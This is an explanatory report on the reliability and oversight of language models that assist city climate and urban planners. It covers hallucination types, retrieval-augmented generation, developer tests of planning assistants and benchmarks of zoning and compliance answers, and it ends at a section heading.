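# Reliability and oversight of language models that advise public planners on climate and urban policy

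## What planners ask language models to do

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that has learned from a very large body of text to write answers to questions and instructions. City and regional planners ask these models how much a city emits and from what sources, what a law or an official target requires, and which measures other cities have taken. They also use the models to draft text, including climate action plans, the public documents in which cities set emission or adaptation targets and the measures to reach them. A mistake in such a plan can end up in a budget or a bylaw, so it matters how often the models are wrong and whether anybody notices in time.

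### The work, in order

UCLG ASPAC's *Developing Climate Action Plans* (2026), a guide from an Asia-Pacific association of local governments, lays out the planner's job step by step. Planners begin with a diagnosis, for which they compile an emissions inventory, an account by sector of the greenhouse gases attributed to the city in a given year. They set targets against that baseline, such as the guide's sample target of a 30 percent cut by 2030. Next they choose measures by comparing cost, feasibility and likely effect. They also have to check whether the city has the power to carry out those measures and whether national law demands more. These are compliance questions, meaning questions about what a law, code, plan or official target requires or allows. Planners then draft the document, which goes through departmental review, public consultation and a council vote or mayoral decree. The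 guide puts the formal legal review after the drafting, but a planner who leaves every compliance question until then will probably have to redo a good deal of work.

LLMs have been used at each of these steps, at least in prototypes. *Evidence-Grounded Multi-Agent Planning Support for Urban Carbon Governance via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for Chinese cities made up of four "agents", each with a narrow job and a fixed output format. One answers factual and compliance questions, another diagnoses the city's emissions, another proposes measures, and the last assembles the report. The test questions cover things planners routinely look up, such as what the municipal transport commission does about transport emissions, which policy instruments belong to a "green building development" programme, and what share of renewable energy Beijing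 has set as its target for 2025.

### How one wrong entry travels

Eastmere, an invented town, emitted 500,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2010 and 400,000 in 2019. Section 8 of a regional Climate Act, also invented, requires every town to cut its emissions to 40 percent below the 2010 level by 2035, which for Eastmere means 300,000 tonnes a year. A planner asks a model to draft the paragraph on the target. The draft gives the correct percentage, deadline and section of the Act, but it gives the baseline year as 2019 instead of 2010.

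Forty percent below 2019 is 240,000 tonnes, so the cut Eastmere has to make from its 2019 level grows from 100,000 tonnes to 160,000. At an assumed €300 for each tonne of yearly emissions avoided, the cost rises from €30 million to €48 million. The finance department copies the €48 million into the investment plan, and the permit office uses the 240,000-tonne ceiling to write tighter conditions for a new heating plant. The council then adopts the target as a bylaw, which makes the wrong baseline year part of local law. If the error had made the target too loose instead, the town would have budgeted for too small a cut and missed its legal duty.

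Departmental review might catch this, but a reviewer who looks up section 8 will find a real section with the right percentage and may well stop reading there. Later readers have less reason to check, since the budget, the permit and the bylaw are all consistent.

This route is normal. UCLG ASPAC added a chapter to its 2026 edition urging cities to write their climate plans into strategic plans, departmental programmes, annual budgets and investment plans, because actions left out of them tend to go unfunded. Any mistakes in a climate plan will also enter these plans and budgets, and the medium-term plans commonly run for three to five years.

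### The case for using the models

The plainest reason for planners to accept some of this risk is the amount of reading. *Extracting Structured Policy Information from Climate Action Plans* reports that more than 260 local governments in California alone have published at least one climate action plan since 2006, in widely varying formats. Seventeen plans from San Diego County held over 1,800 separate policies. A planner who wants to know what comparable cities have done cannot read all that, but software can at least sort it. Choi (2026), in *Mapping and Comparing Climate Equity Policy Practices Using RAG LLM-Based Semantic Analysis*, used ChatGPT to extract transport and energy measures from climate equity plans across the United States and match cities with similar policies. Andrews (2026), in *New Google-backed AI tool aids climate planning*, reported that CDP, an organisation that collects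 environmental disclosures, released a tool in June 2026 with an AI assistant for answering questions about the disclosures of more than 1,000 cities, states and regions.

Staff are short as well. A Royal Town Planning Institute survey of more than 2,500 planners found that 20 percent of its UK respondents expect to leave the profession within three years, according to Specification Online's *One in five planners expected to leave the profession within three years* (2025). The McGovern Foundation, in a profile of a group that builds climate software for cities, puts the share of cities with the people and expertise to quantify their own emissions at roughly 5 percent. The profile has an interest in making the gap look large, but the direction is surely right. Meanwhile the volume of text that reaches a planning office is growing: developers draft planning statements with AI and residents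 generate objections with it, writes Duck (2026), in *What impact is AI having on planning systems?*

Planners can also use language models for translation. UCLG ASPAC recommends consultation surveys in several languages, which a small office can rarely afford to commission. Public employees already report translation as one of their more common uses of these models.

Estimates of how many public-sector employees use AI vary by survey. The best US figure comes from the polling company Gallup. Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* reports that 43 percent used AI at work at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025, up from 28 percent in the second quarter of 2024 and 17 percent a year before that. In late 2025, 21 percent used it daily or several times a week. The current share is probably higher, since Gallup found 52 percent among all US workers in the second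 quarter of 2026, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). ITIF's *Over 70% of public servants worldwide use AI* (2026) bases its much higher figure on a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Only 18 percent of them thought governments were using AI effectively.

These surveys cover any kind of AI and any kind of public employee, so they provide little information about planners. Young (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Workforce*, is more specific about tasks. In a January 2025 survey of 2,000 US state and local employees, 46 percent said they used AI tools in their work. Twenty-five percent said their work had such tools for writing, 20 percent for translation, 12 percent for developing policy, ordinances or programmes, and 11 percent for compliance and regulatory checks. But 42 percent of the sample worked in schools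 and only 1 percent, about twenty people, worked in planning. For *Scoping the potential for digital planning to ease resource pressures*, Potts and Webb surveyed 57 planners in Wales in the spring of 2025. Twenty-four percent used AI or machine learning to process and analyse information, and 16 percent used it to help make decisions. The sample was small and weighted towards senior staff, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that planners were using AI for more than editing text.

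### How a model writes a sentence

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word or number. From everything in front of it (the question, any attached documents, the answer so far) the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. For a prompt $x$, the probability of an answer made up of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is therefore

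$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

Developers first adjust the model's internal numbers until it assigns high probability to real text, then train it further to give answers that people or automated graders rate highly.

The formula has no term for truth, which affects the output only through training. Models are very good on common knowledge because a fact repeated in thousands of documents is also the likeliest continuation of a sentence about it. Eastmere's baseline year, however, might occur in just two PDFs. The model can still learn the *form* of the answer from its training text, since a year nearly always follows the words "compared with emissions in", and it is usually one of a handful common in climate plans. But the model has very little evidence about *which* year is correct. It therefore writes a grammatical sentence with a plausible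 year, and the sentence reads just as smoothly if the year is wrong. A person who half-remembers a figure tends to hedge, but a model does so only where its training has made hedging likely.

More recent models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and many can search the web. Both help, but these models still produce the final sentence the same way earlier models did.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

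The usual remedy is to put the right document in front of the model before it writes. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first finds relevant passages in a document collection, and the model then answers from them. The system that Huang and colleagues built follows the standard sequence:

1. The operators collect the documents (emissions tables, policy texts, case reports, research) and convert them to common formats.
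2. Software splits each document into short passages and labels them with the city, year, sector and type of document.
3. A separate model converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages on similar matters get similar lists. The lists go into a searchable index.
4. When a planner asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and retrieves the closest passages, typically about five. It can also filter by label, for instance to passages about one city.
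5. The LLM receives the question and the passages together and writes an answer that points back to them.

"Closest" in step 4 commonly means the highest cosine similarity, $\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \lVert d \rVert}$, where $q$ is the embedding of the question and $d$ that of a passage. This measures how similar the two are in subject and wording, not whether the passage is current or legally binding. Eastmere's superseded 2016 plan and its replacement would contain almost the same sentence about the target, so they would score almost equally on a question about it. The labels can distinguish the two plans if someone has filled them in correctly. Splitting also causes problems when it puts a table in one passage and the heading with its year and units in another.

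Even when a RAG system retrieves the right passage, the model in step 5 still generates likely tokens, and its answer can include claims the passage doesn't support. Faithfulness is the degree to which an answer contains only what its retrieved sources support. A RAG system can therefore fail by retrieving the wrong text or by misreporting the right text.

### Four kinds of error

The word "hallucination" is most useful for a statement, figure or reference that a model produces without support in fact or in its sources, though people tend to apply it to any false output. An **invented fact** of this kind would be a section 8 that the Climate Act does not contain. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) reports that ChatGPT mostly wrote a data center ordinance that the council in Kingsland, Georgia, passed 3–0. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*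 (Downing, 2026) reports that the ordinance referred to a zoning district that the city reportedly does not have. Inventions are in principle the easiest errors to catch, because anyone who looks for the source will not find it.

**A real figure with the wrong year or place** is harder to catch. Eastmere's 2019 baseline is an example. The town does have a 2019 inventory, so a quick search would find it and seem to confirm the draft. Retrieval systems in particular may be weak on years. Huang and colleagues scored their system's answers for key details and detected a region in all of them but a year in only 72 to 75 percent. That score measures whether a year was present, not whether it was correct.

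A model can also give **a correct figure under a different definition**. Suppose the 400,000 tonnes cover only fuel burned inside Eastmere, while a national database also counts the distant power stations that supply its electricity and lists 520,000 tonnes for the same year. Both figures are correct, but they use different accounting boundaries, meaning the area, sectors, gases and indirect emissions that an inventory counts. A planner who takes the baseline from one and the progress report from the other will find a rise or fall in emissions that never happened, and checking each figure against its source will not reveal the problem.

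Finally, a model can combine **sound facts with a poor recommendation**. In *EcoScapes*, Röhn, Gourmelon and Christlein (2025) loaded the Sixth Assessment Report of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, into a customised ChatGPT and had it write adaptation strategies for two German towns. For Roßtal, a rural community of about 10,000 people, it proposed flood barriers that did not suit the local geography. Flood barriers are a respectable measure, and a reader could verify every statement about them in the IPCC report, but it takes someone who knows Roßtal to see that it was the wrong place to build them. The study covered two towns and relied on manual grading, so it is only an illustration.

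Developers and public bodies propose three safeguards against these errors. An evidence list gives the passages and source details behind an answer so that a reader can check it. An uncertainty flag is a notice from the system that its evidence is missing, weak or contradictory. In the strictest version, the model abstains, which means it declines to answer for lack of evidence. Human verification means that a person checks the output against its sources before anyone uses it, but 28 percent of the employees in Young's survey said that staff rarely or never review AI-generated content.

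## Prototype planning assistants tested by their developers

The first evidence about a new planning assistant usually comes from its developers, who write the questions, run the system and grade the answers. Three such tests appeared in December 2025 and January 2026. The most ambitious, by Huang and colleagues, tests an assistant for Chinese cities that covers the planner's job from looking up a target to drafting the report.

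### Four agents and four collections

The four agents answer questions, diagnose emissions, propose measures and assemble the report. They draw on four document collections: emissions data, policy texts, case reports and academic research. Huang and colleagues' system searches these using only ordinary text similarity. Some other systems use GraphRAG, which first links the places, agencies and policies in their documents into a network.

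The material that comes with an answer matters most for reliability. The design calls for an evidence list with an ID for every passage, the key numbers, the assumptions behind them, and uncertainty flags. If a planner asked about Eastmere's target, such a system would answer "40 percent below 2010 by 2035" and give the ID of the passage from section 8. It would list 500,000 and 300,000 tonnes as key numbers and note the assumption that both count only fuel burned inside the town. If another retrieved passage gave 2019 as the baseline, the system would add an uncertainty flag.

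This is a sensible design that helps planners catch several kinds of error. An invented section of the Climate Act would have no passage ID, or an ID that leads to a text about something else. Stating the baseline year lets the planner notice if it is wrong, and written assumptions would show that one total includes imported electricity and another doesn't. The design doesn't help planners catch a generally sound measure that is unsuitable for their town. Its other checks work only if the planner opens the passages and the model fills in the fields correctly, since the model writes the list of assumptions as well as the answer.

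### What a score of 92 measures

Huang and colleagues ran their factual questions with and without retrieval. With retrieval, the average score was 92.8 for 20 answers and 91.6 for 50. Without it, the averages were 3.0 and 5.2. They also checked the answers for key details. With retrieval, all the answers named a region, 90 to 92 percent gave a numeric value, and 72 to 75 percent gave a year. Their abstract describes detection of regions and numbers as "near 100%", which slightly overstates the result for numbers. Assuming one rate for each set of answers, the only whole-number counts that fit these percentages are 18 of 20 and 46 of 50 with a number, and 15 of 20 and 36 of 50 with a year, which leaves 14 of the 50 without a year.

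Huang and colleagues do not define the score. It can't be a simple average of the three detection rates, because that comes to about 88 for both sets. It must include something else or weight the details unequally. Readers also can't tell whether a wrong number lowers the score. An answer with the right city, the right year and the wrong percentage would pass all three detection checks.

The scores without retrieval are also odd. A general-purpose model should get at least a few questions about Beijing's policies right without documents, since so many people have written about them. An average of 3, on what looks like a 100-point scale, suggests that the scoring gives credit for things only a retrieval system can supply, such as passage IDs, or perhaps that the model had instructions to answer only from documents it never received. In either case, the gap between 5 and 92 would mostly measure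 whether retrieval was on.

But the control runs, which were supposed to work without retrieval, still retrieved some documents. Such a leak normally raises the control group's scores and makes the measured benefit too small. The controls scored almost nothing anyway, so something other than a lack of documents was probably holding their scores down. Retrieval very likely helps with questions like these, but the scores don't give a usable estimate of how much.

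The number of questions is also unclear. Huang and colleagues list ten, yet they report results for 50 answers. Repetition is the likeliest explanation, since two passes through the list make 20 answers and five make 50. Repeated answers to the same question resemble each other, so they carry less information than answers to new questions. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

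$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $m$ is the number of answers per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With $m=5$ and $\rho=0.5$, the 50 answers are worth about 17 independent ones. With $\rho=1$ they are worth ten. A rate of 72 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 58 to 83 percent if it comes from 50 independent answers, and of 41 to 90 percent if it comes from ten.

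Repetition would also change how to interpret the missing years. Fourteen of the 50 answers lacked a year, which is about what one would expect if three of the ten questions never produced one. Some of the questions don't call for a year. For example, a list of the policy instruments in a green building programme can be complete without dates. The low rate for years may therefore reflect the mix of questions as much as a weakness of the system.

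### Why a target needs its year

A question about a target cannot be answered reliably if the year is missing. For example, the answer to the test question about Beijing's renewable energy target for 2025 is more than 14.4 percent of energy consumption, up from 10.4 percent in 2020, according to the city's energy plan as Hou (2023) reports it in *Beijing powers up green energy transition*. Beijing's October 2022 carbon peaking plan has the same 2025 target, as MarkLines' *Beijing issues implementation plans for peaking carbon dioxide emissions* confirms. But that plan also has a target of around 25 percent for 2030, which Enviliance's *Beijing, China, announces Carbon Peaking Implementation Plan* puts first in its summary.

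Suppose an assistant answers "25 percent" and leaves out the year. A planner who opens the plan will find that figure and may take the answer as confirmed. Beijing had to add 0.8 percentage points a year to go from 10.4 to 14.4 percent in five years, but a planner who thought the 25 percent applied to 2025 would believe it had to add 2.9. Also, no one could show that the city had missed a target with no date, because the city could always meet it later.

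Software that only looks for a year in the answer would not solve this. "Beijing's 2022 plan sets a target of 25 percent" correctly gives the year of the plan but omits the year of the target.

Errors are still possible when the place and target year are right. Beijing's state-owned enterprises have their own target of over 15 percent by 2025, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Issues Carbon Peaking Plan for SOEs*. A draft plan for the city's Shunyi district, posted on the municipal government's website, sets a target of at least 12 percent by 2025, excluding aviation. The exclusion probably matters a good deal because the capital's older international airport is in Shunyi.

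| Renewable share | Year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 10.4% | 2020 | The whole city (starting point) |
| Over 14.4% | 2025 | The whole city |
| Over 15% | 2025 | State-owned enterprises run by the city |
| At least 12% | 2025 | Shunyi district, without aviation (draft) |
| Around 25% | 2030 | The whole city |

Three of these figures are Beijing targets for 2025 and would pass a check for a region, a number and a year, but only one is the answer to the question.

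### The report on Ningbo

Huang and colleagues also had the agents produce a complete report on Ningbo, a port city in eastern China, and asked experts to review it. The report scored 5 each for relevance, coverage and coherence. It scored 4 for grounding, or how well evidence supports its statements, because the datasets on the city's emissions used different boundaries and disagreed.

Huang and colleagues do not say how many reviewers there were. A single reviewer's scores would be one person's opinion of one document, and if there were several reviewers, it would help to know whether they agreed. The three perfect scores are for qualities that language models produce easily. A model can write a relevant, well-organised report that covers all the expected headings but uses the wrong baseline. A false figure should lower the score on only one of the four criteria, grounding.

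A reviewer would have had many figures to check, including the year in which Ningbo's emissions are supposed to peak. Huang and colleagues give it as around 2025. *China's Low Carbon Cities Carbon Peak Pledges and Progress on Green Transition* (2018), by the research group iGDP, lists 2018, a date taken from proposals for the city's 13th five-year plan. China Daily's *Ningbo unveils action plan for low-carbon economy* (2022) reports that a later action plan supports the national goal of a peak before 2030. These statements come from different times and levels of government, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But a search that ranks passages by similarity could return any of them, and a reviewer would have to know the history to notice an outdated one.

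Huang and colleagues proposed uncertainty flags but did not test them on the factual questions or on Ningbo, which would have been a natural test because its sources conflicted. Their work therefore provides no evidence on whether the flags work.

### EcoScapes and the towns that models know little about

Röhn and colleagues built EcoScapes for small towns, which have few staff and appear in so few documents that a language model has learned little about them. To supply the missing information, the software looks up a town's coordinates and downloads satellite images of the area. A vision-language model describes the images, and a second, fairly small model turns the descriptions into a climate report. The customised ChatGPT with the IPCC assessment then receives this report in its prompt and writes an adaptation strategy.

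One of the images is a moisture map. For each pixel the software computes

$$\text{moisture index} = \frac{\text{NIR}-\text{SWIR}}{\text{NIR}+\text{SWIR}},$$

where NIR and SWIR are the amounts of near-infrared and short-wave infrared light in the image. Moist areas appear blue and dry areas red. The prompts, however, ask the model to list the spots with "the highest heat levels (red areas)". Dry ground is often warm, but a harvested field is not an urban heat island, and the index contains no temperature. A sound measurement thus acquires a different definition on its way through the system, and the reports go on to discuss heat islands. The software also accepts only images with less than 1 percent cloud cover, which, as Röhn and colleagues acknowledge, favours dry conditions and can exaggerate heat risks.

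The developers tested EcoScapes by generating five strategies with it and five without it for each of two German towns, then grading them from 0 to 5 for usability, correctness and relevance. The evaluator knew which strategies had used EcoScapes. The team considered hiding this but found it impractical because the strategies refer so often to the satellite report.

For Roßtal, the small rural community, average relevance rose from 3.0 to 4.8 with EcoScapes and average usability from 3.2 to 4.2. Relevance improved in all five runs. Erlangen has more than 100,000 people, and ChatGPT already had enough information about it to mention the river Regnitz. Röhn and colleagues report a notable decline there, which they attribute to the satellite report's mistakes about water. The decline looks milder in their run-by-run scores, where average usability stayed at 4.2 and average correctness fell from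 5.0 to 4.4 because of two runs out of five.

The correctness scores are questionable. Without EcoScapes, ChatGPT scored 5 out of 5 in all ten runs, although it had suggested unsuitable flood barriers for Roßtal. The wording in the first run helps explain this, because a recommendation to use flood barriers "where necessary" can't be marked as false. A strategy made up of such phrases can be correct but of little use to the town.

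The graders also seem to have missed an invented detail. Röhn and colleagues note that EcoScapes sometimes reported vehicles, which the satellite images are too coarse to show (even a road and a railway are hard to tell apart). The first Erlangen report mentions "multiple cars and trucks", yet the first correctness score in the Erlangen results is a 5, defined as no mistakes. In the strategy that ChatGPT wrote from this report, the cars and trucks became "heavy vehicle traffic" that contributes to heat stress in the city centre, and that strategy also got a 5 for correctness. The system had no evidence for this statement, though it may well be true, since Erlangen surely has traffic.

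Röhn and colleagues present EcoScapes as a proof of concept that gives small towns preliminary material for the early stages of planning, but they don't say how a planner should check that material. The first strategies refer to the IPCC only in general terms and don't list source passages to look up, so a planner in Roßtal would have to check them against local knowledge.

### Comparing the plans of 192 cities

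Choi's system extracts measures from existing plans, so the main danger is that it misses some. Of 346 US cities with more than 100,000 people, Choi found that 192 had a regional climate equity plan. The documents came to 21,489 pages. The software split them into passages of 1,000 words and chose five for each question by a method called maximal marginal relevance. It starts from the 20 closest passages and repeatedly picks the passage $d$ with the highest value of

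$$\lambda\,\text{sim}(q,d) - (1-\lambda)\max_{s \in S}\text{sim}(d,s),$$

where $q$ is the question, $S$ is the set of passages it has already picked and $\lambda$ was 0.7. The first term favours passages close to the question, and the second penalises passages that repeat each other.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then answered from the five passages. Its instructions were to give page numbers and to write "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. The model judged whether a plan included each of 20 themes in transport policies, strategies and actions, and each of 20 in energy. Finally, the software matched each city with the five cities with the most similar results and listed actions that the original city's plan appeared to lack.

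The average plan included 8 of the 20 transport actions and 6 of the 20 energy actions, and only one plan appeared to include formal energy impact assessments. Choi takes these results to describe the plans, but some of them may instead reflect which passages were retrieved. The average plan has about 30,000 words, and five passages contain at most 5,000. A "no" from the model therefore means only that it did not find the theme in the roughly one-sixth of the plan it was given.

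According to the model's output, Tampa's plan has a section listing actions on page 146, but the actions "are not detailed in the provided context". The software had probably retrieved a mention of the list without the list itself. Choi instead cites Tampa as an example of a plan whose section lacks substantive detail, which in effect treats a gap in the model's evidence as a gap in the city's plan. Checking page 146 would have quickly shown whether the plan described the actions.

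Page numbers help planners check what the model finds, but a "no" answer has no page number. To check one, a planner has to search the whole plan, which is the work the system was supposed to save. This is a problem for the recommendations because they consist of actions the plan supposedly lacks. The list for Las Vegas even includes vanpool services and transport needs assessments, which none of its similar cities had adopted either, according to the same data.

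How many measures does the system miss? Choi did not compare its output with human readings of the plans and claims no equivalence to a human audit. The paper cites an earlier test of ChatGPT by Deng and colleagues, on eight documents from Miami and Chicago, in which average recall was 0.795. Recall is the share of the items really present that a system finds:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{found}}{\text{found}+\text{missed}}.$$

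With the recall Deng and colleagues reported, Choi's system would find about eight of every ten actions in a plan and could wrongly present the other two to the city as gaps. Deng and colleagues did not use RAG, so the recall of Choi's system may be higher or lower.

In *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses*, Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues (2026) had language models fill in a policy survey from public web sources. A second model checked the answers for relevance and evidence, and the team compared them with human responses. On structured items, the models' answers matched the human ones 84 to 95 percent of the time, a rate planners can use to estimate how likely a person would be to answer such an item differently. The answers differed more in free text, where the models tended to describe procedures in greater detail. People also misread policies, so a disagreement is not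 always the model's error.

Choi leaves the planner a larger role than Röhn and colleagues do. The system is meant to aid analysis, and the planner to judge whether a measure suits local conditions, the city's capacity and its politics. The journal version, which Choi wrote with Sangyup Lee, likewise describes such systems as support for professional judgment. This division of labour is reasonable if the planner can trust the list of gaps, which nobody has yet checked.

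### How far developers' tests can go

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen, and developers' tests are most believable when they report failures. Röhn and colleagues had no reason to falsely report that rivers were missing from Erlangen's reports, and Huang and colleagues had no reason to invent the conflict in Ningbo's data.

Successes are weaker evidence, because they show only that a system can produce a good answer under conditions its developers chose. Developers know what is in the document collection and tend to ask questions it covers, whereas a planner without that knowledge will eventually ask about a bylaw that nobody uploaded. The system should then abstain, but none of the three teams measured whether theirs would.

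Planners also ask for more than facts. Andrews reports that city officials can ask CDP's new assistant which adaptation measures are likely to help vulnerable people most. A good score on looking up targets is little evidence that an assistant can answer that kind of question well.

Then there is the number of questions. Suppose a system answers $n$ independent questions without a single error. The highest error rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95 percent level, satisfies

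$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n} \text{ for large } n.$$

Ten correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate as high as 26 percent. To rule out a rate above 1 percent, a developer would need about 300 correct answers in a row to questions that planners typically ask. Because model updates can change the results, as Choi notes, the developer would have to repeat the test after each update.

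## Tests of answers to compliance questions

Ten questions about Beijing are too few to measure how often a model gets the law wrong. Other researchers have asked language models hundreds of questions about rules, and in one case more than a thousand. Scores range from 20 percent or lower to 96 percent. The age of the models explains part of that spread, but much of it comes from differences in the tasks.

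### One heat pump, five steps

Rules are local, councils amend them, and the exception to a rule can be many pages away from it. Suppose a homeowner in Eastmere wants to install a heat pump with its outdoor unit 1.5 metres from the side boundary, and asks the planning office whether the zoning code allows it. Under the town's (invented) code, a planner would go through five steps:

1. The zoning map puts the house in district R2. The map is a separate file, and nothing in the text of the code connects addresses with districts.
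2. Section 4.3 requires every structure in R2 to stand at least 3 metres from the side boundary.
3. The definitions in section 1.2 count fixed machinery more than 1 metre high as a structure. The unit is 1.2 metres high, so the 3-metre rule applies.
4. Section 9.6 exempts heat pumps that produce no more than 40 decibels at the boundary. This one produces 38.
5. In the spring the council lowered the limit in section 9.6 to 35 decibels. The online code doesn't include the amendment yet.

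The answer is no, but a quieter unit could go in the same spot. A model that stopped at step 3 would also answer no, and the homeowner would move the unit or give up. If the model stopped at step 4, it would answer yes, and the homeowner would install an illegal heat pump. A test that scored only the yes or no would give full marks to the model that stopped at step 3.

Retrieval could easily miss some of this. The definition of a structure shares almost no words with a question about heat pumps. The amendment may be a single line, such as "in section 9.6, replace 40 with 35", which a similarity search is unlikely to return. The map isn't text, and drafters can also get districts wrong, as in the Kingsland ordinance.

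Tests should therefore check more than whether a citation is real. The position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes that the cited authority must also support the claim in the right jurisdiction, on the right date and with the right legal status. An answer that cited the old section 9.6 would fail the date requirement.

Tests of answers to compliance questions measure two abilities, extraction and judgement. Extraction means finding and restating a rule, such as the noise limit for heat pumps. Judgement means deciding whether a particular project complies, which requires knowing the rule, everything that modifies it and the facts of the project. Huang and colleagues' questions about targets and policy instruments tested extraction.

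### A planning exam

*UrbanPlanBench* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 300 multiple-choice questions from China's 2022 qualification exam for urban planners. The questions were split equally among planning principles, professional knowledge from related fields such as transport and economics, and management and regulations. Most questions had one correct option out of four. A fifth had two to four correct options out of five, and the models did very badly on those. The models had no documents to consult, so the test measured what they remembered of the rules.

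| Percent correct | Principles | Professional knowledge | Management and regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 13 models trained mainly on English | 31 | 33 | 27 |
| 12 Chinese models | 46 | 56 | 46 |
| Best model (Qwen2-70B) | 62 | 71 | 64 |
| Pass mark for planners | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Only Qwen2-70B, a Chinese model, passed all three subjects. The only human benchmark is the pass mark, which about 10 percent of candidates reach each year, so a model that failed may still have done as well as a typical candidate.

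Zheng and colleagues report that models did worst on regulations, averaging 34.5 percent compared with 38.2 on principles, though their scores for the individual models average 36 on regulations. But the Chinese models averaged 46 on both subjects, and the two strongest models did better on regulations than on principles. The gap comes entirely from the models trained mainly on English, whose training text presumably included little Chinese planning law. Planners can therefore expect a model to be weak on rules that are rare in its training text, especially a small town's bylaws.

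Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's score on regulations rose from 37 to 49 when it could retrieve passages from textbooks and past exams. The same model had scored 30, rather than 37, in the main test, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

It is unclear how far these scores still hold, because the newest models tested date from mid-2024 and there appears to be no published rerun with later ones. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest substitute, and tests models on Hong Kong's fire safety code. On 400 multiple-choice questions, Grok-4 scored 90 percent, Gemini 3 Flash 89 and Claude Opus 4.5 86.

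Most of the difference between 35 percent and 90 percent must come from the questions, because Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that appears in both tests, scored 35 percent on the Chinese regulations and 77 percent on the Hong Kong questions. The Hong Kong questions are in English, and Qiu and colleagues drafted them with GPT-5 before experts corrected them. Still, an open model from 2024 had already passed the Chinese exam, so today's leading models would very likely pass it too. The 2025 averages are out of date as a measure of what models know.

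Models' scores still depend on whether the instructions name the place. When Qiu and colleagues left Hong Kong out of the instructions, Grok-4's score fell from 90 to 84 percent and Claude Opus 4.5's from 86 to 81. A planner who doesn't name the jurisdiction may get another city's rule.

### Reading municipal codes at scale

Planners can give a model the text of the code, so it rarely needs to recite the law from memory. The most careful test of how well a model answers from the text is in *The Costs of Housing Regulation* (Bartik, Gupta and Milo, 2026), for which three economists used GPT-4 Turbo to extract zoning rules from the codes of more than 5,800 US municipalities. Their questions came from the Pioneer Institute, whose experts had recorded the rules of towns around Boston by hand in 2004. On 30 of these towns, set aside for the final check, the model correctly answered 96 percent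 of yes/no questions, such as whether a town allows multifamily housing. On numerical questions, its answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the correct ones.

Reaching 96 percent accuracy took a good deal of human work. The model got 83.5 percent of the questions right with retrieval and the original wording. Rewriting the questions and telling the model to reason step by step raised this to 86 percent. Adding background information on each question, including the human coders' assumptions, raised it to about 94 percent. Splitting questions into steps added the last few points. For example, to find the longest frontage a town requires for single-family houses, the model first listed the districts that allow such houses and then looked up the frontage in each, because the two facts are usually in different parts of the code.

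A planner who uploads a code and types a question is using a method much closer to the 83.5 percent version. In *Measuring Housing Regulations at Scale*, on the blog arpitrage, one of the economists warns that ChatGPT is not always accurate when used this way. Long documents are part of the reason. In a separate comparison, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered "I don't know" to 39 percent of the numerical questions when it received the entire code and to 13 percent when it received selected passages.

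The correlation of 0.87 is harder to interpret than the 96 percent. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and for any constants $a$ and $b>0$,

$$\text{corr}(a+bx,\;x)=1.$$

A model that overstated every minimum lot size by 10 percent would correlate perfectly with the true values but be wrong about every town. Economists comparing thousands of towns could still use its answers, but a planner who needs the minimum lot size for one permit could not.

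Bartik and colleagues also rechecked the human coding only where the model disagreed with it, so a mistake shared by the model and the experts counted as a correct answer. Most disagreements arose because towns had changed their rules since 2004, which shows how quickly correct answers go out of date. In the rest, the model's main problem was misreading the relevant passage, which it did in nine cases. It missed the passage in two others, and four questions had no clear answer.

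In a further check on California towns, accuracy was 89 percent after the economists dropped ambiguous cases, such as rules that differ between corner lots and other lots. Dropping them is reasonable for building a dataset, but these are the cases people bring to a planning office.

*What Do City Codes Say About Climate Risk?* (Salazar-Miranda, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to identify which sentences in the codes of 204 US cities concern natural hazards, and which hazards they concern. This is a simpler task than extracting rules. Flooding accounted for 61 percent of the hazard text but only 9 percent of the average city's risk. Heat waves accounted for 1 percent of the text or less but 8 to 9 percent of the risk.

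A person coded 299 sentences to check the model. Of the sentences the model had accepted as relevant, 88 percent really were, and it had found 86 percent of the relevant sentences in the sample it rated. The second figure may not hold for the codes as a whole. The sample contained 148 sentences that the model had accepted and 62 that it had rejected, so the two percentages imply that about 21 of the 62 were relevant after all:

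$$\frac{130}{130+21}\approx 0.86.$$

In the full set, the model accepted about 52,000 sentences and rejected about 249,000. If a third of the rejected sentences were relevant, the model would have missed more relevant text than it found. It would have missed far less if the 62 were mostly borderline cases. Agreement was lowest for heat waves, though on only five sentences. The finding that cities barely regulate heat therefore needs a closer check before anyone bases policy on it.

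In Salazar-Miranda's data, the median hazard provision is in a section that the city first adopted in 1998 and last amended in 2020. A model that learned the original version, or retrieved an old copy, would often give a rule that no longer applies.

### Errors with the law at hand

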